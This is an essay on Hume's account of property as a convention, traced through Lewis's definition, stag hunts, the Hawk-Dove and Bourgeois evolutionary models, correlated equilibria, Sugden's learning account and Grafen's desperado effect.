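# Property as a Convention: Hume, Game Theory and the Problem of Much Stronger Newcomers

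## What does it mean to say that property is a convention?

Possessing a thing means having physical control of it, whether or not anyone thinks that control is rightful. Property is possession that other people accept as giving the possessor a claim against them, so they leave the thing alone even when its owner is asleep or a hundred miles away. Philosophers have long disagreed about where such claims come from. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that they rest on a convention in which people leave each other's goods alone because each of them benefits as long as the others do the same. In the twentieth century, game theorists and biologists put this idea into mathematical form, and experimenters looked for the behaviour in animals and people. But if people respect property because they benefit when others do the same, it is hard to see what would restrain a newcomer who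 had no part in forming the convention and is strong enough to do without it. There are real cases of this in colonial history, and the question has recently come up again about advanced AI systems.

### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of Morals*, the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), starts with human affections. He thought other philosophers had described people as far more selfish than they are. Few people love any one person better than themselves, yet in most people the kind affections taken together outweigh the selfish ones, and most heads of households spend the larger part of their fortune on their wives and children. But this generosity is limited to relations and friends, and a man who robs strangers to enrich his children disturbs the peace about as much as one who robs to enrich himself.

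Hume then compares three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of a person's mind. An attacker can destroy the advantages of a person's body but gains nothing by it, since a man who blinds another sees no better. But someone else can carry off external possessions, which are as useful to the thief as to the owner, and there are never enough of them for everybody. So possession is unstable, and Hume regards this instability as the chief obstacle to living in society.

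Hume thinks natural morality cannot solve this problem, because people's untaught sense of right is partial in the same way as their affections. For example, they blame a father who prefers a stranger to his own children. The remedy has to be an invention, which he calls an "artifice". People who have grown up in a society and learnt its advantages notice that most quarrels are about external goods, and they try to make these goods as secure as those of mind and body. They can do this only if everyone leaves others in peaceful enjoyment of what they have. This restraint is in each person's interest, because people keep more under the rule than they would in a general scramble. Hume therefore thinks the rule depends on whether people are clever enough to see where their interest lies, and that it is idle to ask here whether human nature is good or wicked.

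Hume also tests this reasoning. If scarcity and limited generosity produce the rule, then removing either should make the rule pointless, and he finds that it does. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty of it. Close friends hold things in common, and married couples, he says, lose track of what belongs to whom. Pomona College's *Hume on Property* (2022), a set of notes for a university course, adds a case of extreme scarcity. If there is one canteen of water and two people will each die without it, neither gains anything by leaving it to the other. So the argument works for moderate scarcity. It also assumes that people can make trouble for anyone who robs them, a condition Hume makes explicit only in his later remarks on creatures too weak to resist.

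### Why it is not a promise

Hume defines a convention as "a general sense of common interest", which people show to one another and which leads each to act on the assumption that the others will too. For example, I leave you your goods provided that you leave me mine. All members of society enter into this convention, but Hume denies that it is a contract, because keeping promises is itself one of the practices he wants to explain. He repeats the point in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A promise to keep promises would bind only people who already think that promises bind.

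Hume's example is two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. He says language and money work the same way. A seller accepts gold that is of little use to him because he expects the next seller to accept it, and nobody ever arranged this. A founding contract for language is not even conceivable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who agree to call a cow a cow.

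The rule has no founding moment but "arises gradually". People learn from each breach how much trouble breaches cause. More important for Hume, experience also gives each person evidence that the others have drawn the same conclusion and will keep acting on it, and he says that restraint rests on this expectation alone. He describes solitary savages who meet, see the difficulty and agree on a rule, but he admits that this compresses something that happened by small steps. He doubts that people ever lived for long without any such rule, since every parent of more than one child has to lay one down to keep the peace.

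### The rowers as a game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which what each person gets depends on the others' choices as well as on their own. The people are the players, their possible courses of action are strategies, and a payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player. The Pomona College notes rank the outcomes in the boat. Each man likes best to get across, which takes both of them; next best is to sit idle; worst is to row while the other sits. With 2, 1 and 0 for these, and A's payoff first in each cell, the game is:

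| | B rows | B sits |
|---|---|---|
| **A rows** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A sits** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium, usually called a Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If both men row, a man who stops lowers his payoff from 2 to 1, so rowing together is an equilibrium. Sitting together is also an equilibrium, since a man who starts to row alone lowers his payoff from 1 to 0. Their common interest in crossing is therefore not enough to make them row. Suppose A puts the chance that B will row at *p*. Rowing is then worth 2*p* to A on average and sitting is worth 1, so A does better to row only if *p* is above one half. With other payoffs the threshold would be different, but there would still be one. I read this as the exact form of Hume's remark about expectation, since there is no promise to raise *p* above the threshold and experience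 of other people's conduct has to do it.

Games with this structure are called stag hunts, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2009) describes variations that show how much depends on the oars. If the men sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, and the game is a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other, with a pair of oars each and a hot dinner across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. Without the dinner, this second game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man prefers to rest whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both rowed.

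Whether property resembles the first boat or the last is what divides Hume from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote a century earlier. On the Pomona College reading, Hobbes thought that a person does best of all by taking from someone who does not take back. With 3 for that outcome, the choice between taking a neighbour's goods and leaving them looks like this:

| | B leaves | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
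| **A takes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Taking is now the better choice whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take. Hobbes concluded that there is no property until a sovereign punishes takers. John Locke held that people have rights to property before there is any state or convention, by a natural law that reason can discover. Hume agreed with Hobbes that people make property and with Locke that it can exist without a government. Locke also thought that people come to own things by joining their labour to them. Hume objected that a herdsman takes possession of a meadow by letting his cattle graze there, which is hardly joining his labour to it.

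To answer Hobbes, Hume needs to remove the payoff of 3 for taking when the other person does not. The Pomona College notes reconstruct his reason: a person who starts taking will soon find that the other takes too, so one-sided taking cannot last. The notes replace that payoff with a question mark and add that it is not obvious Hume may leave it out. As far as I can see, he may not do so for a single meeting between strangers. His argument depends on what happens after the theft, and on whether the victim can do anything about it.

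### What Lewis added

The American philosopher David Lewis gave Hume's notion an exact definition in his book *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes Lewis's account, together with the work that followed it, as arguably the received view in philosophy. He started from coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in more than one way and gain by doing so. Two friends want to dine together, say, and either of two restaurants will do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation is a convention if and only if:

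1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the rest to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. when all follow it except perhaps one, everyone prefers that this last person follow it as well;
5. some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time, would have met the fourth condition equally.

All this must be common knowledge in the group, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

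Much of Lewis's account was already in Hume: the mutual benefit, the absence of a promise, the belief that others comply, and the reason for complying that this belief provides. Vanderschraaf (1998), in *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*, argues that Hume had a general theory of strategic interaction, not just examples that happen to have the structure of games. Lewis mainly added the hierarchy of common knowledge, the preference about *other* people's conduct in the fourth condition, and the requirement in the fifth that there be an alternative, which makes conventions arbitrary.

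Requiring that a convention have an alternative helps show what is arbitrary about property. In the boat, the alternatives are different ways of rowing, such as a quick stroke or a slow one. Sitting still is not an alternative convention, because a man who sits gets a payoff of 1 whatever his partner does and so has no wish for the partner to sit too. With property, Hume separates the need for some stable division of possessions, which he calls "obvious, strong, and invincible", from the rules that give this field to this person, which may rest on slight and even frivolous grounds. People could have had other rules for assigning possessions, but he thinks they could not have had a society without any.

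The fourth condition causes more trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economist Robert Sugden observed that a person who keeps what he holds and yields what others hold would rather they always yielded to him than followed the same rule. The rule can be an equilibrium, but it fails Lewis's fourth condition, so a theory of property as a convention needs a weaker definition than Lewis's. Without that condition, the definition is also closer to what Hume wrote, and a convention is a regularity that each person prefers to follow provided that the others do, where another regularity could have served instead.

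Requiring common knowledge may also be too strict. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008), points out that on the standard formal treatment almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society. Hume requires only experience of how others behave. Prokic (2021), in *Hume's "Third Way"*, rejects the equilibrium reading altogether and interprets Hume's convention as a cooperative game with binding threats, whose outcome nobody could improve for himself without making someone else worse off. On this reading, it is difficult to say what makes the threats binding before there is any government.

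### Interest first, approval later

So far the only motive for complying with the convention is interest, which lies more in the whole practice than in any single act. An honest man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot" may well harm both the public and himself. Hume compares benevolence to a wall, which rises with each added stone, and justice to a vault, where each stone would fall without the support of the others. But interest alone does not explain why people call theft wrong, since they condemn even thefts that neither harm them nor, as far as they can see, threaten the practice.

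Hume explains separately why people come to see breaking the rule as wrong. People first adopt the rule out of self-interest, which is enough to maintain it in a small society. When the society grows into a tribe or a nation, a person tempted to steal no longer notices that his own breach leads to disorder, but he still notices other people's breaches. He feels the victims' distress through sympathy, which for Hume is the process by which one person's feelings pass to another, and he calls what causes the distress a vice. He then comes to apply the same general judgment to himself. Parents, politicians and concern for reputation strengthen the feeling, although Hume insists that politicians could never have produced it from nothing.

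People can approve of a practice only once it exists, and their approval is a fairly weak motive. Hume concedes that sympathy with the public interest cannot control the passions, though it can influence what people praise and blame. He relies on upbringing and reputation for much of the restraint. A person influenced by neither has only self-interest as a motive to follow the convention.

Lewis has a similar account of how a convention becomes a norm. People see that others expect and want them to conform, and they reproach anyone who does not. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows at most that conventions tend to become norms, and that people could follow a Lewis convention without ever thinking that anyone ought to. Hume could accept this, since on his account people followed the rule for a time before they thought it a duty.

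### The sensible knave

Hume saw that a person can have an interest in the whole practice of property without having an interest in keeping its rule every time. In the *Enquiry*, he imagines a "sensible knave" who agrees that society needs property and that honesty is generally the best policy, but who steals when a theft would enrich him without noticeably damaging the social order. The Pomona College notes restate the difficulty in modern terms, treating the security of possessions in a large society as a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute to it. One person's conduct will not decide whether the rule survives, so the knave gains more by stealing whether or not others keep it.

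Hume begins his reply by conceding that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be a little difficult to find one that convinces him. If his heart does not rebel against the reasoning, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue. Hume adds that honest people have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also have the pleasure of watching knaves ruin themselves, because a man who means to cheat in moderation meets a temptation he can't resist and loses his reputation and everyone's trust for good. Even a knave who is never found out has given up his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

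This reply does little to persuade the knave. The prediction that knaves will overreach applies to imprudent knaves, not to one who steals only when it is safe. The appeal to peace of mind works on people who already care about their integrity. *Stability, Convention and the Sensible Knave* (2000), a doctoral dissertation, defends Hume by arguing that he needed self-interest to move only enough people, enough of the time, for property to arise and last. I find this convincing as an account of how the practice survives, but it gives the knave himself no reason to stop. It also assumes that any one knave is small relative to the society he robs. Hume's knave fits that assumption because he picks thefts that do no considerable harm to the whole.

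### Possession without law

A last objection is that none of this is about property. Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the ‘Economics of Property Rights’ Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, reserves the word for rights that a legitimate legal authority acknowledges and can enforce. On this view, before there is a state, people have only possession and customs about possession. He is criticizing modern economists rather than Hume. One of them, Yoram Barzel, defined property by a person's ability to enjoy the use of a thing, so that a thief who keeps his loot acquires a property right in it.

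Hodgson argues that the dispute is about more than words. Owners can borrow against a legal title, which requires registries and courts, and economists who look only at control will miss how this works. They will also misjudge people's motives. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler, who surveyed several hundred people in Chicago and argued from the results that people obey the law partly because they think they should, and not only because of what they expect to gain or lose.

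A follower of Hume can readily accept that a thief does not own what he has stolen. For Hume too, property is more than control. It is "a stable possession, deriv'd from the rules of justice". He refuses to let present possession settle ownership once a society exists, because that would reward every theft and rule out restitution. He also gives courts a role, since he leaves the question of who should have a thing to statutes and precedents where public utility does not settle it. The disagreement is over what property ultimately rests on. Hodgson's answer is legal authority, but a Humean will ask why anyone obeys a judge. Part of the answer must be that people expect others, including the bailiffs, to obey him too, which makes the authority of courts another convention. Tyler's respondents also fit Hume's account, since Hume's second motive leads people to respect a rule beyond its usefulness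 to themselves.

Hodgson's point about credit still stands, because mutual restraint among neighbours is not enough to let a bank lend against a field. He also holds that custom works through the shared understandings of small communities and cannot sustain a large, complex society on its own. Hume agreed, and thought that people need a government to hold them to the rule once their interest in order has become remote.

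## How can respect for possession hold with no one to enforce it?

Hume's answer to Hobbes has to explain why people would leave each other's goods alone before any government exists to punish theft. Biologists found a reason in the 1970s while studying why animals settle so many disputes over territory and mates without serious fighting. In their models, possessors fight for what they have and intruders expect them to. This is enough to keep intruders away as long as losing a fight would harm them more than the prize would benefit them.

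### The contest without roles

The basic model is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals of equal strength meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each wins half the time and the loser suffers an injury that costs it C, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes V and leaves the Dove with 0. Two Doves settle the matter peacefully and each gets the resource half the time, which is worth V/2. Biologists count these payoffs in offspring, so a strategy with a higher payoff becomes more common. With V = 40 and C = 60, the payoffs to the animal on the left are:

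| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −10 | 40 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 20 |

Economists know this game as Chicken, and *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) lists applications from providing public goods to nuclear deterrence. It has three Nash equilibria. In two, one player plays Hawk and the other Dove, and in the third both choose at random. Two players with nothing to tell them apart can't coordinate on either of the first two, because neither knows which of them is supposed to play Dove.

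In a population of Doves, each would average 20, but a single Hawk among them would get 40 from every contest and leave more offspring. Hawks on their own would average −10, and a Dove among them would do better with 0. The population therefore ends up as a mix of the two. If a share *p* plays Hawk, a Hawk averages 40 − 50*p* and a Dove averages 20 − 20*p*. These are equal when *p* is 2/3, or V/C in general. Everyone then averages about 6.7, a third of what they would average if all were Doves. Injuries account for the difference, since four contests in nine are between two Hawks.

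To show that this mixture will last, one needs an exact test for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, state one. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I when it meets strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
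- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost nobody except the established type, so it normally dies out if it does worse against that type than the type does against itself. If the two do equally well, the outcome depends on which does better in the rare meetings with mutants. The mixture of Hawks and Doves resists mutants in this second way. Every strategy averages 6.7 against the mixture, but the mixture averages −6.7 against mutant Hawks, which average −10 against each other, and 33.3 against mutant Doves, which average 20 against each other. The argument is the same whether each animal fights two times in three or two thirds of the animals always fight.

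### Adding a possessor and an intruder

Suppose one of the two animals was there first, and both can see which. Each animal is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the rest. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, adds a third strategy, Bourgeois, in which an animal plays Hawk if it is the owner and Dove if it is the intruder. He assumes for now that ownership changes neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight.

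The new payoffs are averages over the two roles. Take a Hawk that meets a Bourgeois. When the Hawk is the intruder, the Bourgeois defends its possession and they fight, for an average of −10. When the Hawk is the possessor, the Bourgeois gives way and the Hawk keeps 40. The average is 15. A Dove gets 0 as the intruder and 20 as the possessor, because the intruding Bourgeois only displays, so it averages 10. Two Bourgeois never fight. The possessor keeps 40 and the intruder leaves with nothing, and since each holds both roles equally often, each averages 20. The full table, which also appears in V and C in a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, is:

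| | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −10 | V = 40 | (3V − C)/4 = 15 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 20 | V/4 = 10 |
| **Bourgeois** | (V − C)/4 = −5 | 3V/4 = 30 | V/2 = 20 |

Bourgeois passes the first ESS test because it earns 20 against itself, while an invading Hawk earns 15 and an invading Dove 10. It always does better than the Dove, since V/2 is more than V/4. It does better than the Hawk if V/2 is more than (3V − C)/4, which reduces to V < C. Hawk and Bourgeois behave identically as possessors and differ only as intruders. An intruding Hawk fights and earns (V − C)/2 on average, which is less than the 0 an intruding Bourgeois gets by walking away if V < C.

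The old mixture of Hawks and Doves is no longer stable once animals can see who was there first. A lone Bourgeois in that population has an average payoff of 6.7, the same as everyone else. But Bourgeois average 20 against each other, while the Hawks and Doves average only 13.3 against a Bourgeois, so the Bourgeois multiply.

If V is greater than C, the rule fails. With V still at 40 but C lowered to 20, an invading Hawk earns 25 among Bourgeois who earn 20, so Hawks take over. They then average 10 each, half of what they would have had under the rule, and no one gains by switching to a more peaceful strategy, since a Dove among Hawks gets 0 and a Bourgeois gets 5. The four Hawk-Dove payoffs are now 40, 20, 10 and 0, in the same order as the 3, 2, 1 and 0 of Hobbes's table. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2018) also identifies the game as a prisoner's dilemma, which deference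 to possessors does not solve, when half the value of the prize exceeds the harm each fighter can expect. This condition is equivalent to V > C. On this model, Hume is right only about things worth less than the injury a taker risks, and Hobbes is right about the rest.

Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, contrasts the view that people created property by acting together with the view that they drifted into it by convention. Harold Demsetz, the economist who gave the first view its modern form, argued that property appears when resources become more valuable. His example was a people in Labrador who divided their hunting grounds among families after European traders began to buy beaver fur. Krier notes that if property is a Hawk-Dove convention, rising values should instead threaten it, because they push V towards C. The Labrador case does not refute this, because the families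 also gained a right to retaliate against trespassers, which presumably raised the cost of taking as the furs became more valuable.

### Who makes the possessor fight?

A rule that depends on punishment raises the question of who will punish those who fail to punish. Yee mentions the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued that a norm survives only if a second norm enforces it. The second norm would then seem to need a third, and so on. In the Hawk-Dove game, respect for possession doesn't need a second norm, because a possessor fights for a thing worth having and most intruders back down.

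A possessor who meets a Hawk does better by leaving, which yields 0, than by fighting, which yields an average of −10. Standing firm is the better policy only while enough intruders respect possession. If a share *q* of intruders fight, a possessor who stands firm averages 40 − 50*q* and one who gives way averages 20 − 20*q*, so standing firm is better as long as *q* is below 2/3. Possessors are in a position similar to that of Hume's rowers. People expect possessors to resist because they usually do, and possessors resist because they expect most challengers to give up.

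The model also covers only possessors who are present, but property requires people to respect the goods of owners who are asleep or away, as they mostly do. The same deterrent can protect those goods only if a taker expects the owner to find out and come after him.

### Equal contestants as a test case

Maynard Smith and Parker sort the differences between two contestants into three kinds. One animal may have more to gain, for instance because it has already built a nest in the territory. One may be the better fighter. Or the difference may be an uncorrelated asymmetry, which affects neither what winning is worth nor who would win a fight. They write that "no example can be given" of an uncorrelated asymmetry, because any actual difference probably has some effect on value or strength.

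Maynard Smith and Parker still analysed the case in which owners and intruders are equal, and they had a good reason. If owners usually keep their territories, a sceptic can say that owners are slightly stronger or keener, and the argument is then about whether such small advantages are enough to explain the result. Maynard Smith and Parker avoid that argument by removing the advantages. If a difference that has no effect on the fight can still settle the contest, small advantages aren't needed to explain why owners keep their territories. They claim only that convention can settle contests even if owners and intruders are equal, not that they really are equal.

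They prove that when both contestants know their roles and V is less than C, there are two ESSs. In one, possessors fight and intruders retreat. The other is the paradoxical strategy, in which intruders fight and possessors retreat, and nothing in the model so far rules it out.

The result holds even when animals cannot injure each other. Maynard Smith and Parker also analyse a "war of attrition", in which animals can only display and the one that persists longer wins. The animals lose only time and energy. Without roles, the stable pattern is for each animal to set a random limit on what it will spend, with an average limit of V, and the expected gain from a contest is zero. With roles, a population can settle on the rule that the possessor is prepared to spend more than V and the intruder leaves at once. An intruder that tried to outlast the possessor would spend more than the territory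 is worth. Under this rule, contests end immediately and each animal gains V/2 on average, or 20 in the running example.

The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. First, both animals must know which is the owner and which is the intruder, since a difference that neither can detect cannot affect what they do. Second, the genes that determine an animal's strategy must be independent of whatever makes it an owner or an intruder. Any animal may find itself in either role, and Maynard Smith and Parker ask what it would be best to do in each.

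### Following a signal

Possession is one way to settle which of two people gives way, and in principle a coin toss would do as well. Suppose A plays Hawk on heads and Dove on tails, and B does the opposite. On tails, A expects B to fight, so he gives way and gets 0 rather than −10, though he would have preferred heads. On heads, he expects B to give way, so he fights and gets 40 rather than 20. Neither player gains by departing from his rule, whichever way the coin falls. The game theorist Robert Aumann described this kind of arrangement in 1974 and called it a correlated equilibrium. The players observe something outside the game, each has a rule for acting on it, and nobody wants to depart from his own rule given what he has observed.

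The Bourgeois strategy is a correlated equilibrium in which the signal is who got there first. If V < C, the player who arrived second would rather yield than fight the possessor. If V > C, no signal can make a player yield, because each does better by fighting whatever the other does.

Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, describe how this idea entered the philosophy of convention. Lewis gave an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where every local call used to cut out after three minutes. If both people rang back, both would find the line engaged, and if both waited, nothing would happen. The custom was for the original caller to ring again. Vanderschraaf later widened Lewis's definition by replacing Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, and Herrmann and Skyrms call the result a correlated convention. Possession and the telephone rule are both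 examples, since in each case one person acts, the other holds back, and a visible difference between them settles who does which.

Showing that a convention would be stable does not show that a population will reach it. Herrmann and Skyrms simulated populations that began with one Hawk and one Dove and grew according to the payoffs of a Hawk-Dove game. Occasionally a new type appeared with a rule such as "fight if my thumb is longer than yours", with no limit on the number of traits such rules could use. After 100 rounds, one such rule had spread to more than three quarters of the population in only 5.6 per cent of 500 runs, while unconditional Hawks and Doves still dominated in more than half. After 600 rounds the figure was 26.2 per cent, and it was still rising when the simulations became too large to continue. Conventions of this kind may well prevail eventually, but a population can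 go without one for a long time.

### Learning in place of genes

Human rules of property can change much faster than genes. Sugden (2005), in *Property*, a chapter of a book first published in 1986, starts from Hume's remark that the rule arises gradually. He asks whether self-enforcing rules of property could develop among purely self-interested people with no formal law. V and C now measure how much a person wants the thing and how much he minds losing a fight. A strategy spreads because people who try it learn from experience that it serves them well.

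The earlier numbers illustrate how such learning could work. Suppose people initially ignore who had a thing first, and fight two times in three whether they are possessors or intruders. Fighting and yielding then do equally well on average, so nobody has a reason to change. Now suppose that possessors, perhaps by accident, start to fight 70 per cent of the time. An intruder who fights averages 5 and one who yields averages 6, so intruders gradually learn to fight less. Once only 60 per cent of intruders fight, a possessor averages 10 by fighting and 8 by yielding, so possessors learn to fight more. Each change reinforces the other until possessors always fight and intruders always yield. Nobody has to understand the rule or intend it. If intruders had fought a little more at the start, the same process would have led to the reverse rule.

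Keeping to one side of the road is a simpler case of a rule that needs little enforcement. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers break the laws on seat belts and windscreen wipers, and some drive drunk, but even they usually keep left. Two drivers who meet on the road want the same thing, whereas in a property dispute the intruder would prefer a different rule at the moment he has to give way.

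People can develop quite detailed rules of possession in this way. Under an unwritten rule in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast, the first person to reach a stretch of shore after high tide could once take as much driftwood as he wanted, and later arrivals left him alone. He piled the wood above the tide line and put two stones on each pile to mark it as his. If it was still there after two more high tides, anyone could take it.

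Sugden's theory needs three assumptions. The first is that people play the same kind of game many times against opponents they do not recognise. Without repetition they could not learn what works. Anonymity matters because people who know each other can bargain or take revenge, and peace between them would need a different explanation. Maynard Smith and Parker set aside neighbouring territories and dominance hierarchies because an animal in either situation probably remembers its opponent.

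People must also read the cue the same way. If two Bourgeois players each believe they were there first, they fight and average −10. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, 2014) identifies unmistakable roles as an assumption of the classical model that may not hold in nature. The two stones on the driftwood made the cue easier to read when the gatherer had gone home.

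The remaining assumption is that the roles are interchangeable, so anyone who yields today may be a possessor tomorrow. This makes the rule benefit everyone. A person who holds each role half the time averages 20 under the rule and 6.7 without it. Someone who is always the intruder gets 0 under the rule, so he would be better off if everyone ignored possession and fought two times in three. He still does best to yield in each contest, as long as C stays above V, but he has no reason to want the convention to survive.

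The permanent intruder is also a problem for Sugden's account of how the rule becomes a moral one. Sugden (2005) argues in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone follows it and each follower has an interest in his opponents following it too. A Bourgeois gets 20 against another Bourgeois and −5 against a Hawk, so he has good reason to resent people who take things by force. (He would get 30 against a Dove, but few people object when others give way too readily.) A permanent intruder has nothing for a Hawk to take, and he would prefer that possessors did not defend what they have.

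Yee tries to show that the roles need not be shared equally. In his model, each player is the owner in a fraction *f* of contests, and *f* depends on the supply of land. If there are *g* plots for each person, with *g* no greater than 1, and everyone has the same chance of getting one, then *f* is about *g*/(1 + *g*). With a plot for everyone, *f* is one half, and with one plot for every ten people it is one eleventh. Deference to possessors is an ESS for any *f* above zero, provided that V is less than C. This is again because a Hawk does worse than a Bourgeois only when it intrudes, and intruding loses on average, however rarely the Hawk is an owner. So even a tiny chance of ownership seems to be enough, although Yee keeps the cost of fighting the same when land becomes scarce.

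### When the propertyless have nothing to lose

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, the biologist Grafen (1987) accepts Maynard Smith and Parker's logic but objects that V and C depend on what the rest of the population does, and that respect for ownership changes both in ways that undermine that respect.

Respect for ownership raises V, because an animal that wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time. Its effect on C is more damaging. C measures how much worse off an animal is if it fights and loses than if it retreats, so C cannot exceed what the animal could expect from retreating. If only territory holders breed, and owners hold all the territories and keep them, an animal that retreats will almost certainly never breed. C is then close to zero, even if the loser of a fight always dies.

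The Bourgeois rule can undermine itself as it spreads. Suppose an intruder that retreats can expect later offspring worth 60, and that losing a fight kills it. The loss from defeat, C, is then 60, and the rule is stable if the value of the disputed territory, V, is 40. As the rule spreads, vacant territories disappear, until an intruder that retreats can expect only 10, and C also falls to 10. An intruder that fights now gains (40 − 10)/2 = 15 on average and one that retreats gains nothing, so an invading Hawk averages 27.5 among Bourgeois who average 20. Any rise in V, which this example leaves out, would increase the Hawk's advantage. C can never exceed what the intruder could expect if it retreated, so the rule is stable only if that is worth more than the thing in dispute.

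Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It makes the Bourgeois strategy unstable under three conditions:

1. territories last for some time;
2. an animal needs a territory in order to reproduce;
3. vacant territories are rare.

If these hold only approximately, he adds, the argument is only slightly weaker. It applies even when owners are better fighters than intruders, because an animal with no other prospects will fight even with a small chance of winning. But when vacant territories are common, neither side has a reason to fight, and an owner can leave and find another as easily as an intruder can.

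The underlying problem is that some rules create permanent losers. Grafen calls a difference between contestants divisive if respecting it means that some individuals, from some point in their lives, always lose. Adult size is divisive because the smallest adult will always be the smallest. Precedence for the young is also divisive, because an old animal will never be young again. Precedence for the old is not divisive, since a young animal that yields can expect its turn later and has something to lose by dying in a fight. Ownership of a long-lasting territory is divisive, like size, because an animal without a territory has little hope of ever getting one.

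Maynard Smith and Parker had already expected more fighting where the loser of a territorial contest has little chance of finding a place elsewhere. Grafen adds that the rule's own success can produce this situation. His objection also undermines the assumption of a fixed cost, on which Yee's result depends. C cannot be assumed to stay high when *f* is very small, because most people then own nothing and are unlikely ever to own anything.

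Grafen wrote about animals and counted only offspring as a payoff. People without property may still have their health, their families or a wage to lose, and any of these keeps C high. His argument applies to Sugden's learners to the extent that property is the only way to get the things people value. In that case, learners without property would find from experience that yielding gets them nothing and that a failed attempt to take something leaves them hardly worse off.

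Much of the Bourgeois result survives. Grafen agrees that deference to possessors can settle disputes over things that matter little or that come up again soon. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A butterfly that yields one patch can find another within hours, so none of the three conditions holds and the rule can be stable. Contests between male lions over a single female may be similar, since each contest affects only a small part of a lion's chances of breeding.

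For long-term territories, Grafen expects fights, with the total harm from them roughly proportional to the number of animals without a territory. He also warns that such a population can seem to respect ownership more than it does. An animal without a territory has to look for vacancies and find out which owner is weakest, so it will approach many owners and withdraw from nearly all of them. An observer will see intruders give way many times and may miss the one serious fight at the end. In that case the animals respect the strength of particular owners, which Grafen distinguishes from respect for ownership.

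## Why does the rule favour the possessor?

Maynard Smith and Parker's proof that deference to possessors can be stable also applies to the paradoxical strategy, under which possessors give way and intruders fight. With V = 40 and C = 60 again, each animal in a population that follows the paradoxical rule gets 40 as the intruder and 0 as the possessor, averaging 20. A Hawk in this population takes 40 when it intrudes but has to fight for what it possesses, and averages 15. A Dove averages 10. A Bourgeois does worst, averaging 5, because it fights for its own territory and only displays when it intrudes. No rare type does as well as the established one, so the rule is stable.

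Suppose a population contains only Bourgeois and paradoxical animals, with a share *b* of Bourgeois. A Bourgeois averages 5 + 15*b* and a paradoxical animal averages 20 − 15*b*. These are equal when *b* is one half, so whichever type starts in the majority takes over. If chance decided which type started in the majority, about half of all territorial species would surrender their territories to the latest arrival. But animals often leave the first finder of a resource unchallenged, and biologists have found little evidence of possessors that give way without a contest. The model must therefore leave out something about possession.

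### Hume's rules for deciding who owns what

In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume points out that a general rule of leaving possessions alone is useless until people know what belongs to whom. He rejects giving each thing to the person it suits best, because one thing may suit several people and everyone judges such questions in his own favour, so the quarrels that the convention was meant to end would start again. People therefore need rules that don't depend on merit or need, under which a miser keeps even what is entirely useless to him.

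Hume imagines people who have just agreed to respect each other's possessions and must now decide who gets what. The solution that occurs to them at once is that everyone keeps what he already has. People grow fond of things they have long used, he says, and can easily do without things they have never had. Once a society exists, four other rules take over:

- **Occupation:** the first person to possess a thing owns it.
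- **Prescription:** long possession gives a title when nobody can establish who came first.
- **Accession:** an owner also owns lesser things closely connected with his property, such as the fruit of his garden and the young of his cattle. Hume's list includes the work of slaves.
- **Succession:** children inherit from their parents.

Most of these rules are useful. Inheritance, for example, encourages parents to work and save. But Hume suspects that the rules are "principally fix'd by the imagination". When two things are already related, he argues, people like to add a further relation to complete the union, just as they put similar books next to each other on a shelf. Property is a relation between a person and a thing, so people assign it where they already see some relation between the two. Since property is constant possession, the relation that most resembles it is present possession.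 A rule in favour of intruders would give each thing to someone with less connection to it.

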